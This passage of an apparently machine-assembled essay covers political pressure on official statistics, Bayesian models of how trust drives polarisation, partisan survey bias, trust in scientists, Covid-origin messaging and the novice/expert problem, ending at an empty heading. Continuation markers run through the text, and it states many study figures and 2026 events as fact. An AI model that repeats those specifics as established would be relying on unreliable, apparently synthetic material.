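The Senate confirmed a new commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, a few hours after that report. Trump had first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. Matsumoto is an inflation specialist who joined the BLS in 2015. He told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance, along with the supporting research. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said she was much less worried about him than about Antoni.

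Degradation is the more visible problem. Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) were vacant at the start of 2026, and that most of the jobs it has advertised since are entry-level. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, found similar losses at the Census Bureau. For lack of money, the BLS collected fewer consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left the country without an unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in BLS history, and without monthly inflation rates for October and November.

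Survey response rates have also fallen. About nine in ten sampled households took part in the monthly employment survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did by 2025. The decline began long before the firing, and statistics offices in other rich countries face it too. It matters most when the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. Suppose 5 percent of workers are unemployed, and 60 percent of the unemployed answer, compared with 70 percent of those with jobs. The survey will then show unemployment of 4.3 percent. Statisticians can correct for differences they know about, such as age and region, but not for every reason people don't answer.

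These weaknesses also make false accusations easier to believe. Fewer or later replies can lead to larger revisions, and the president treated a large revision as proof of fraud.

### Which safeguards worked

Countries have written down many rules to protect official statistics. The United Nations adopted a set of principles in 1994, which tell statistical offices to choose their methods on professional grounds and explain them in public. The European code adds protections for the head of the office. A US government directive makes agencies announce release dates in advance and limits who can see major figures early. The three recent cases tested such rules in practice:

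| Safeguard | Argentina, 2007–2015 | Greece, from 2010 | United States, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for the people in charge | Failed: the government removed the head of the price index | Failed: courts convicted Georgiou for using his legal independence | Failed: the president dismissed the commissioner during a four-year term |
| Published methods | Weak: outsiders could not reproduce the index | Useful: common EU rules let Eurostat check the accounts | Useful: anyone can see why job estimates change |
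| Release dates set in advance | Little help, because the figures were false | Useful: EU deadlines forced regular reports | Mostly held, except during the shutdown |
| Outside data | Strong: provincial indexes and online prices | Limited: few outsiders can see a state's accounts | Partial: state records and private payroll data |
| International review | Slow: the IMF's censure came after six years | Strong for the figures, weak for Georgiou | Little part so far |

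A fixed term gave the least protection. It sets how long a commissioner should normally serve, but McEntarfer's did not prevent the president from firing her. The American figures were protected because hundreds of career staff produce them by published methods, so replacing one person at the top changes little. That safeguard could weaken, because the administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, and Groshen fears it will include statisticians. The administration has also disbanded the outside boards that advised the bureau on its data. Governments can replace all the expert members of a body at once, as the US health secretary did with the national vaccine committee in 2025.

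Release dates set in advance stop a minister from holding back bad news until after an election, but they don't guard against a false number released on time. Published methods help more, because outsiders can repeat the calculation if they can also get the data.

The checks that worked best came from people the government could not easily punish. Cavallo collected his prices from abroad, Eurostat answered to the EU, and the Soviet state needed its physicists to build bombs. But none of them could remove the people responsible. The manipulation in Argentina and the Soviet ban on genetics ended only after a change of leader. The outside evidence mattered then because the new government could use it to rebuild.

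Outside data are also easier to find for some subjects than for others. Supermarkets post their prices online, but no private firm can run a census or make every employer report its payroll. Companies that publish their own estimates of US employment often adjust them to match official records, so if those records became unreliable, the private figures would get worse too.

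## Why do people given the same evidence stop agreeing?

Suppose Maya, Tom and Lena each think there is a 50 percent chance that a new product is safe. Then all three hear an agency announce that it is safe.

- Maya thinks the agency is reliable. She expects it to call a safe product safe 95 percent of the time, and a harmful one safe 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, so her credence rises to about 90 percent.
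- Tom thinks the agency would have called the product safe whatever its tests showed. The ratio is 1, and he stays at 50 percent.
- Lena thinks the agency tends to lie, and reassures the public mainly when it has something to hide. She expects it to call 40 percent of safe products safe and 80 percent of harmful ones. The ratio is 0.5, and her credence falls to 33 percent.

If the agency then announces that a separate test also went well, Maya moves to 99 percent and Lena to 20 percent. An agency that answers its doubters with more announcements can therefore widen the disagreement.

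What an agency says also affects how much people trust it. Suppose Omar and Ruth each see a 50 percent chance that the agency is as reliable as Maya thinks and a 50 percent chance that it approves everything, as Tom thinks. Omar is 90 percent sure that the product is safe, and Ruth is 90 percent sure that it is harmful. When the agency calls it safe, Omar's confidence that the agency is reliable falls from 50 to 46 percent, but Ruth's falls to 16 percent. Ruth reasonably trusts a source less when it contradicts what she believes, but she will then learn less from its next announcement.

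### When scientists distrust each other's results

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, added this kind of distrust to Zollman's model, in which scientists choose between an old treatment and a slightly better new one. All the results are honest and every scientist sees all of them. But scientists give less weight to results from colleagues who disagree with them. Their rule amounts to moving only part of the way to the credence they would reach if they trusted the result completely:

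share of the way = 1 − m × d, but never less than zero

Here d is the difference between the two scientists' credences, and m is how quickly distrust grows with disagreement.

Let m be 2, and suppose the new treatment works either 60 or 40 percent of the time. An optimist has a credence of 0.6 that it is the better treatment, and a sceptic has a credence of 0.2. The optimist tries it on ten patients and seven recover, which raises the optimist's credence to 0.88. A sceptic who fully trusted this report would move to 0.56 and start using the new treatment. But because the two started 0.4 apart, the sceptic moves only a fifth of that distance, to 0.27. They are now 0.61 apart, so the sceptic ignores whatever the optimist reports next. The sceptic also keeps using the old treatment, so never produces any evidence about the new one. The sceptic would take the optimist's reports into account again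 only if a run of bad results lowered the optimist's credence far enough.

The community stays divided only if m is greater than 1. When m is exactly 1, even a firm sceptic gives a little weight to everyone, and the community eventually agrees, but takes two or three times as long as it would without distrust. When m is 1.1, only scientists with a credence below about 0.08 ignore a colleague whose credence is 0.99. When m is 2, nearly everyone who prefers the old treatment ignores that colleague.

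Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the communities ended up divided, 40 percent agreed on the truth, and 10 percent agreed on the falsehood. The exact shares mean little because they depend on the settings and because a single permanent holdout counts as division. More distrust also left more scientists believing the falsehood. In another version, scientists treated a distant colleague's report as evidence for the opposite conclusion, as Lena does, and this usually made things worse.

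O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with research on Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Most doctors think a short course of antibiotics cures it, and that lasting symptoms come from earlier damage or other illnesses. A minority think the infection can persist and treat it with antibiotics for much longer. A controlled trial found no benefit from long treatment, but in some animal studies the bacterium survived intense courses of antibiotics. Both groups want to help the same patients and can read the same papers. But many in the majority regard the minority as quacks, and many in the minority think the majority serves industry, so neither group learns much from the other.

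O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence. In their model, m sets how quickly distrust grows as beliefs diverge. If m is 1.5, a sceptic whose confidence in a claim is 0.1 ignores evidence from a believer at 0.9, but evidence from a reviewer at 0.5 moves the sceptic 40 percent as far as fully trusted evidence would. Scientists should not trust everybody, because some sources are biased, as the tobacco industry's research committee was. O'Connor and Weatherall think it would be safer to distrust colleagues whose data persistently differ from most other people's than to distrust those who reach different conclusions.

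Their later model, in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), covers several unrelated questions at once. If people judge a source by its opinions on all the questions together, they can split into factions that disagree on every one of them. This may partly explain why a person's view of climate change often predicts their view of vaccines, although the two subjects have little to do with each other.

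### How much people disagree about facts

Supporters of rival parties often give different answers to factual questions. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) note in *You Cannot be Serious* that US unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 survey, over 80 percent of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, compared with about 30 percent of strong Democrats. In a 2010 poll, 45 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats said that Barack Obama was born abroad. The political scientists Miriam Sorace and Sara Hobolt found that Leave and Remain voters in Britain also disagreed about how the economy was doing after the Brexit referendum.

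People give some of these answers to show support for their side. In 2017 Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's was plainly larger, but 15 percent of Trump's voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters.

If people give wrong answers they don't believe in order to support their party, paying them for correct answers should reduce those mistakes. Prior and colleagues tested this in 2004 and 2008 by asking Americans about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Mistakes that favored a person's own party were 11.5 percentage points more common than mistakes that didn't. Among people who earned a dollar or two for each correct answer, the gap was 6.1 points. In the 2008 study, a message asking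 people to answer as accurately as they could reduced the gap about as much as payment did. Mentioning President Bush in the questions seemed to halve the effect of both the message and the payment, although that difference could be due to chance.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that paying people for correct answers cut the gaps between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by 55 percent in one experiment and 60 percent in another. When they also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gaps shrank by about 80 percent. For example, the two parties' estimates of how unemployment had changed under Bush would usually be about 0.9 percentage points apart. Paying for correct answers would cut this to 0.4 points, and paying for "don't know" as well would cut it to 0.2.

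But people who admit that they don't know haven't agreed on a fact. Nearly half of the answers were "don't know" when people were paid for choosing it, and Bullock and colleagues scored that answer the same for Democrats and Republicans, which accounts for some of the extra reduction. Their experiment therefore found a good deal of shared ignorance as well as some hidden agreement. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review by John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz, adds that many people have no settled belief about a question until they are asked it in a survey, and make up an answer on the spot.

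In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan welcomed the results but drew a gloomier conclusion, that people vote under conditions much like those of the unpaid survey. Nobody pays voters for being right, and one vote almost never decides an election.

Other researchers have found beliefs that hardly change when people are paid to answer accurately. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar reported in 2021 that substantial gaps between the parties remained when they paid for correct answers, partly because people who could look up the answer preferred sources friendly to their party. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair used several methods to test whether Republicans who said fraud decided the 2020 presidential election really believed it, and concluded that nearly all did. So surveys probably exaggerate disagreement about economic statistics that few people follow, but not about a claim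 that a party's leaders repeat for years. Rauch thinks a democracy can't do without certain shared facts, including who won an election.

### Exposure to misinformation

Studies of web browsing have found that untrustworthy sites receive a small share of news visits, although many people blame the disagreement that remains on too much exposure to falsehoods online. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked Americans' browsing in the last weeks of the 2016 election campaign. About 44 percent visited at least one untrustworthy news site, but such sites made up only about 6 percent of the news pages people read. The fifth of people with the most conservative reading habits made 62 percent of the visits to those sites. On Twitter, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1 percent of the voters they followed accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. Sacha Altay and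 colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets received about 2 percent of visits to news sites in the United States, Britain, France and Germany between 2017 and 2021, but a larger share of the activity on Facebook.

Audiences this small can't explain why half a country doubts something, but they may still matter a lot, since a few thousand committed people can storm a parliament or start a measles outbreak. These studies leave out television, politicians and friends, and most of the data come from before people began asking chatbots for news.

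False beliefs are far more common than visits to fake news sites. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) cites a survey of 16 countries in which 70 percent of people believed at least one false or unproven health claim, such as the claim that raw milk is healthier than pasteurised milk. That figure depends on how many claims the survey asked about. If 20 percent of people believed each of six unrelated claims, 74 percent would believe at least one.

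Accurate reports can also mislead people. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links about vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers flagged as false received 8.7 million views, while a single accurate Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination received nearly 55 million. Readers couldn't tell from the headline how many doctors had been vaccinated and were fine. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the flagged falsehoods. This is selective sharing, as in the tobacco campaign, except that users and algorithms did the selecting, and many of the users didn't intend to mislead anyone.

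### Echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two things that people often call echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other views, perhaps because all their friends agree with them. In an echo chamber, they do hear other views but have learned to distrust everyone who holds them. Better information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because leaders warn their followers in advance that scientists and journalists will deny their claims. When scientists do, the prediction has come true, so the followers trust their leaders more and, like Lena, treat reassurance as evidence of danger.

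Epistemic bubbles seem to be fairly rare. Richard Fletcher, Craig Robertson and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen estimated that about 5 percent of internet news users across seven countries get their online news only from outlets on one political side. In each of those countries, more people read no online news. But a survey of what people read can't show how common echo chambers are in Nguyen's sense, because their members may read the other side's newspapers without believing them.

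Experiments that expose people to the other side have had mixed results. Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that shared messages from the opposing party. After a month, Republicans had become more conservative, while Democrats had hardly changed. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers learned things that Fox had barely covered, and became more likely to think Fox would hide bad news about Trump. Most of these effects faded when the payments stopped and the viewers went back to Fox. These viewers were evidently in something closer to a bubble, since in a full echo chamber they would have learned to dismiss CNN.

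Nguyen thinks people leave echo chambers when they come to trust someone outside. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as a leader of the American white nationalist movement and abandoned it after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting him to dinner. This can work, but it is slow and hard to organise for millions of people.

### Trust in scientists

Distrust of scientists, which may be what divides people, has grown since 2020, almost entirely among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* reported in January 2026 that 77 percent of US adults were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest, down from 87 percent in April 2020. According to Pearson, Pew's figure fell from 85 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2025 among Republicans, and from 91 to 90 percent among Democrats. Between 2020 and 2023, the public lost confidence in all eight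 groups Pew asked about, including business leaders and elected officials as well as scientists.

A gap in trust between parties can open without anyone changing their mind. Suppose two parties of 100 people each have 70 members who trust scientists. If ten trusting members of one party swap places with ten distrustful members of the other, one party has 60 trusting members and the other has 80. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that something like this has happened over several decades, as religious Americans moved towards the Republicans and graduates towards the Democrats. But Republican confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, much too fast for people changing parties to be the main cause.

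In a survey of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, respondents gave scientists an average trust score of 3.6 out of 5, and the United States was in the top third. Pearson reports that people on the right trusted scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and Britain, but that in countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia, people on the left trusted them less or politics made no difference. Ben Seyd, a political scientist who has reviewed the evidence, finds little sign of a general crisis of trust and thinks the bigger problem is that scientists' messages have little influence.

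The Policy Institute at King's College London surveyed 4,262 UK adults in May 2026 and found that 63 percent had high trust in scientists (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, *Trust in scientists*, 2026). Whether people thought scientists were "on the side of people like them" mattered more to their trust than whether they saw scientists as experts. Among Green supporters, 71 percent felt that scientists were on their side, compared with 32 percent of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The gap was wider for trust in climate scientists, which was high among 84 percent of Green supporters and 19 percent of Reform supporters (Times Higher Education, *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'*, 2026).

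A single survey can't show whether people trust scientists because they feel scientists are on their side, or feel that way because they already trust them. And if most people already accept that scientists know their subject, expertise won't explain why some trust them more than others, even if everyone would stop trusting scientists who turned out to be incompetent. But other answers also suggest that people worry more about motives than about expertise. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports that only 42 percent had high trust in scientists who work in government and 34 percent in those who work for private companies, though taking a job at a company doesn't make a scientist less expert.

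In the same survey, 46 percent agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders don't like, and only 16 percent disagreed. Oostrom found roughly this in psychiatric drug trials, so at least some of the distrust is accurate.

### How much of the distrust was earned?

Early statements about the origin of Covid-19 are a good test case because we now know some of what the scientists were saying in private. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak organised the letter. His organisation had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion, but the letter declared no competing interests. The Lancet published a fuller disclosure 16 months later.

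In March 2020 Kristian Andersen and four other scientists wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible" for the origin of Covid-19. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, promoted the paper on the agency's blog, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease adviser, cited similar research at a White House briefing. Messages made public in 2023 showed that Andersen had thought a laboratory escape quite likely in early February 2020 and still had some doubts in April, after the paper came out. Andersen says he changed his mind as new evidence arrived, as scientists should, but readers of the paper saw little of his remaining doubt.

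Some officials were more careful. In April 2020 the US intelligence agencies said the COVID-19 virus was not man-made, but they were still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. In February 2021 a joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The next month, the WHO's director-general said the team had not investigated that possibility enough.

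The scientists may well have been right about the origin. In a 2024 survey, 168 experts put the chance of a natural origin at 77 percent on average, and of a research accident at 21 percent. A WHO advisory group also favoured an animal origin in 2025, but said it could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not shared the necessary records. The scientists' mistake was to present a probable answer as a nearly certain one, and to treat people who asked about the alternative as cranks. Journalists and other scientists later exposed this, as Rauch says, but they took more than a year.

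Suppose someone was 80 percent sure that health officials admit their doubts even when it is awkward. Suppose also that they thought candid officials would hide their doubts in a case like this 10 percent of the time, and less candid officials 60 percent of the time. Learning that officials had hidden their doubts should cut that person's confidence in officials' candour from 80 to 40 percent (from odds of 4:1 to 2:3). This is a large drop, but it concerns candour on politically awkward questions. The concealment is much weaker evidence about whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked, for example, because large randomised trials had tested that and regulators in many countries had checked it.

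In *Science Denial*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Gabriele Contessa argues that people who reject science usually care about the truth but have lost trust in the institutions that look for it, sometimes for good reason. In the US opioid crisis, medical experts vouched for new painkillers, regulators approved them without properly assessing the risks, and hundreds of thousands of people died. Contessa thinks this kind of justified distrust helps less justified distrust spread.

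In *The Problem is Epistemic. The Solution is Not*, published on the Blog of the APA, the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that institutions have not become measurably less reliable. He thinks the main cause is instead group identity, because people trust whoever the groups they identify with trust. He would therefore put less effort into fact-checking and more into organisations such as unions, where people who differ politically have practical reasons to rely on each other.

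Both could be partly right. Institutions may be no worse than they were fifty years ago while the public hears more about their failures. But failures alone can't explain the American figures, because Democrats and Republicans lived through the same pandemic and only Republicans lost much confidence in scientists. Identity must have caused much of that difference. It may have affected Democrats as well, since those who learned that scientists had overstated their case but lost no confidence in them may have changed their minds too little.

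## How can an outsider decide whom to believe when experts may be captured?

Someone who suspects that a health agency is captured still has to decide whether to take the vaccine it recommends. Most people can't judge the evidence, so they have to judge the experts. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Today people usually rely on the doctor's licence, but the medical board that issues it could be captured too, as could the universities that train the board's members and the government that may appoint them.

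### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't become an expert in time to decide between them. Capture weakens all five kinds of evidence he said the novice could consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

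A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater knowledge, but warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. People with money can pay for coaching, and a government can silence the other side. Once Lysenko had won, Soviet audiences rarely heard an objection his supporters couldn't answer.

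The number of experts on each side means little unless their judgments are at least partly independent. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently, but Goldman shows that a second opinion adds evidence as long as the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. Suppose one expert, who is right 70 percent of the time, says that a drug works. A patient who thought the drug had a 50 percent chance of working should now put the chance at 70 percent. A colleague then checks her work, and would endorse her conclusion 90 percent of the time if the drug works and 45 percent if it doesn't. His endorsement doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 82 percent. But if his employer wants the drug approved, and he would endorse it 90 percent of the time either way, the patient should stay at 70 percent, because even his occasional refusals don't depend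 on whether the drug works.

Degrees and licences show that a candidate satisfied the people in charge of a field, who in Soviet biology were Lysenko and his allies.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But many researchers don't disclose their ties, and politicians can accuse honest experts of bias, as they did with Georgiou in Greece. Goldman thinks a bias that a whole field shares is even harder to detect, because everyone the novice might ask shares it too.

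Alvin Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject, and probably passes some of it on to students. But a good record doesn't show whether a government has since captured the office that earned it. People may also measure the wrong outcome, like the cardiologists who counted regular heartbeats instead of deaths.

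### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can make three judgements about a scientist.

- Expertise: Anderson ranks people on a ladder that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field, whom others have elected to academies or given major prizes.
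- Honesty: warning signs include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents.
- Responsibility: trustworthy scientists share their data, submit their work to peer review and answer criticism. A person who says there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of them leading to modern whales, and then simply repeats the claim has failed this test. A listener can notice that without knowing anything about whales.

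The public should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, accept their conclusion if they do, and otherwise suspend judgement. Anderson tried this on climate change. The first lasting result of a Google search was a Wikipedia article, which quickly led to Naomi Oreskes's survey of research papers. In that survey, 75 percent of the papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it.

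These criteria work well when an honest field faces a few industry-funded dissenters, but they can mislead when the field itself is captured. Lysenko would have been at the top of the ladder in 1948. Anderson also counts it against scientists if they avoid the journals, go to the press first or publish alongside cranks, but honest dissenters might do all of this if the journals were closed to them. Her test of whether people answer criticism is more reliable. Anyone who read Kolmogorov's defence of Mendel and then Lysenko's dismissal of mathematics could have seen that Lysenko had not answered him.

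The philosopher Neil Levy raises a more general objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's, but thinks these criteria only extend trust from sources a person already believes to new ones. Climate sceptics, for example, often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on each other's work. All scientists do this to some extent, and only people who know a field well can say how much is too much.

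Levy is probably right that no checklist will persuade someone who distrusts Wikipedia, journals and newspapers. But few people distrust everything. Someone who rejects the health agency may still believe a cousin who is a nurse, and can start by asking that cousin which other sources to trust.

### Deferring or judging for oneself

Levy advises people to defer to the expert consensus where there is one. In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) points out that people with unorthodox theories often do a lot of research. For example, some online groups that opposed mask rules during the pandemic taught members to analyse county infection data and banned links to outside interpretations. He thinks such efforts go wrong because expertise is very narrow, so even a specialist in one branch of neuroscience may be unable to assess claims in another.

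He does recommend what he calls shallow research, which means consulting mainstream sources to find out whom to believe. For example, someone who comes across the Holocaust denier David Irving could read a popular book by the historian Richard Evans instead of going through the German archives. People can also study the evidence to understand a subject better, as long as they don't expect to refute the experts.

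Levy goes further and says that "self-reliance does not tend to outperform unreliable authority". This seems too strong. Many Argentines estimated inflation more accurately than their government did in its published figures, though they did so by adjusting the official figure rather than ignoring it. Levy softened a related claim about the reliability of consensus after a reviewer reminded him how many published findings had failed to replicate. His policy also relies on a captured field's own experts to expose it, and they have the most to lose by speaking out.

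In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were equally persuasive but contradicted each other. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and decided to believe the professors. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule, which means that finding it convincing gives him no evidence that it is true.

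Alexander admits that this has a drawback. People who act on arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody accepts is wrong. A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of Buck v. Bell, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Eminent lawyers and scientists had persuasive arguments for eugenics, and the only justice to dissent was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considered wrong about nearly everything else. Alexander advises people both to resist clever arguments for strange conclusions and to trust prestigious experts, but in 1927 those two rules would have conflicted.

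Outsiders have more reason to judge for themselves if experts judge no better than they do. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. That may be a good reason to doubt a pundit's forecast, but astronomers still predict eclipses better than anyone else. Novices who reject experts for being biased also have to rely on their own judgement, which is biased too.

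Goldman and Anderson's position, that outsiders should defer to experts only when certain conditions hold, therefore seems the most sensible of the three. But it is hard to find conditions that an outsider can check and that whoever has captured the experts can't easily fake.

### Bounded distrust

In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Alexander proposes learning how a dishonest source usually misleads people. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News but sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. The liberal should believe the report, because Fox slants stories but doesn't invent shootings. Alexander thinks experts observe similar limits and will usually suppress a fact they dislike rather than flatly deny it. In Sweden, researchers who found that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes faced misconduct charges, which he considers politically motivated.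 Yet criminologists did not sign a statement that immigrants there commit no more crime than natives. Climate scientists have signed statements that humans are warming the planet, and Alexander takes this as evidence that it's true.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied in *On Bounded Distrust* that the limits have moved and that few people know where they are now. He would still believe Fox about the stadium, but for more specific reasons. The report describes a physical event, anyone could soon expose it if it were false, and a story about a shooting doesn't help a channel that opposes gun control. If a channel that favoured gun control reported a shooting without footage, he would go from nearly certain to about 95 percent confident. He also warns that a source may sacrifice its whole reputation for one lie if the stakes are high enough.

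Zack M. Davis raised a different problem in 2023. As Davis restates it in *conflict theory of bounded distrust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a person who assures others that an authority wouldn't lie about something may understand the authority well, or may be on its side. One reply was that understanding coded language doesn't make someone an accomplice, since an honest police officer recognises a veiled bribe as easily as a corrupt one. That is true, but an outsider still has to work out whether the person giving the assurance is on the authority's side.

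Alexander's limits clearly didn't hold at Argentina's statistics office. They depend on how risky it is to lie, and the government there reduced the risk by fining economists who contradicted it. The limits also do more to stop experts from inventing facts than from overstating their judgements. Andersen and his colleagues invented no data about the origin of Covid-19, but they sounded surer in their paper than in some of their private messages.

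### Signals that are harder to fake

Some evidence remains useful because it would be very difficult or damaging for whoever controls the experts to fake. For example, a statement against the speaker's own interest deserves some weight because people seldom invent facts that hurt them. However, a speaker may admit something minor to seem candid about a more important matter.

Agreement between rivals is also informative. The Soviet Union had a strong motive to expose a faked Moon landing, yet it accepted that the Americans had got there. But rivals sometimes share an interest. The big tobacco companies competed for customers but campaigned together against the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

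Outsiders can track how often experts are right if the experts make specific predictions that can soon be checked. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, are one way to organise this.

An institution can also give its raw data to its opponents, who can then check its conclusions as Kolmogorov checked Ermolaeva's. This check works only if the opponents are competent and free to publish, and if nobody tampered with the data beforehand.

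Outsiders can look at how an institution handled its past mistakes. They have more reason to trust it if it found an embarrassing error itself than if it admitted one only after journalists exposed it.

### An example: is the tap water safe?

Suppose a factory has leaked a solvent into the river that supplies Nora's town. The state water agency says the tap water contains 3 micrograms of solvent per litre, below the legal limit of 5. A residents' group says the agency is lying. The agency's director used to work for the factory's owner. Nora isn't a chemist. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the level is under the limit, and a 50 percent chance that the agency is captured.

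An outsider might think an agency is equally likely to be honest or captured, and that the level it measures is equally likely to be under or over the limit. She expects an honest agency to report a level under the limit 95 percent of the time when that is true and 5 percent of the time when it is false, and a captured agency to report it every time. Averaging the two, she expects to hear that report 97.5 percent of the time if the level is under the limit and 52.5 percent of the time if it isn't. Hearing it raises her confidence that the level is under the limit from 50 to 65 percent.

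Nora then checks what the two sides agree on. Both say that the leak began in March and that solvent reached the town's water intake, so she accepts both claims. She also learns that the agency gives the residents' group half of every sample. The group sent its halves to a laboratory in another state and published the result, 3.2 micrograms, although it had hoped for a scandal. If such a laboratory reports a level under the limit 90 percent of the time when the level is under the limit and 10 percent of the time when it is not, her credence rises to 94 percent.

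This is only weak evidence that the agency is honest. Nora should now put the chance of capture at 54 percent, because a captured agency would also have published the true figure when it suited the factory. The agency's past is more informative. Two years ago it discovered that it had understated the lead in the town's schools, and it announced the mistake a month before an election. If an honest agency would do that 60 percent of the time and a captured one 15 percent, the chance of capture falls to 23 percent, and her confidence that the level is under the limit rises to 97 percent.

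The agency also predicts that the level will fall below 1 microgram by October, while the residents' chemist expects it to pass 10. Nora can't judge their models of how the solvent spreads, but she can compare both predictions with October's result.

Nora still can't tell from any of this whether 5 micrograms is a safe limit. The limit rests on studies that solvent manufacturers paid for and no rival has repeated, and any illness might take thirty years to appear. An honest agency could therefore measure the water correctly and still be wrong about the danger. Nora could look for stricter limits in countries that don't make the solvent, but if those countries use the same limit, they may have copied it. She is also trusting the local newspaper's reporter, because she read about the laboratory result there.

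A suitable filter for her kitchen tap costs forty dollars, so she can protect herself without knowing the answer. The town council has to decide whether to ask for the factory's closure, which would eliminate 400 jobs. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, its members would still have to judge how much risk to accept to keep those jobs.

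## Does science correct its own errors, and which reforms help?

The legal limit for solvent in Nora's water rests on studies that nobody has repeated. She might accept it anyway, believing that science eventually finds its own mistakes. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher, gave the best-known argument for this view in the late 19th century. Someone who draws 100 beans at random from a huge bag and finds 70 white ones will estimate that 70 percent are white. That estimate could be 9 points off, but after 10,000 draws it will rarely be off by more than 1 point. Continuing to use the same method reduces the error it produced. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher, defended a similar idea in the 1930s. He argued that if a stable frequency exists, anyone who keeps matching their estimate to what they have seen so far will eventually get as close to that frequency as they like.

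The philosopher of science Larry Laudan objected in 1973 that Peirce had shown this only for estimating quantities but claimed it for science as a whole. More draws improve an estimate, but evidence against a theory doesn't supply a better one. Doctors could have kept counting deaths from bloodletting without ever discovering that bacteria cause pneumonia. Peirce's argument also gives no time by which errors will be corrected, and it assumes that the draws are random and all reported.

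### When journals publish only positive results

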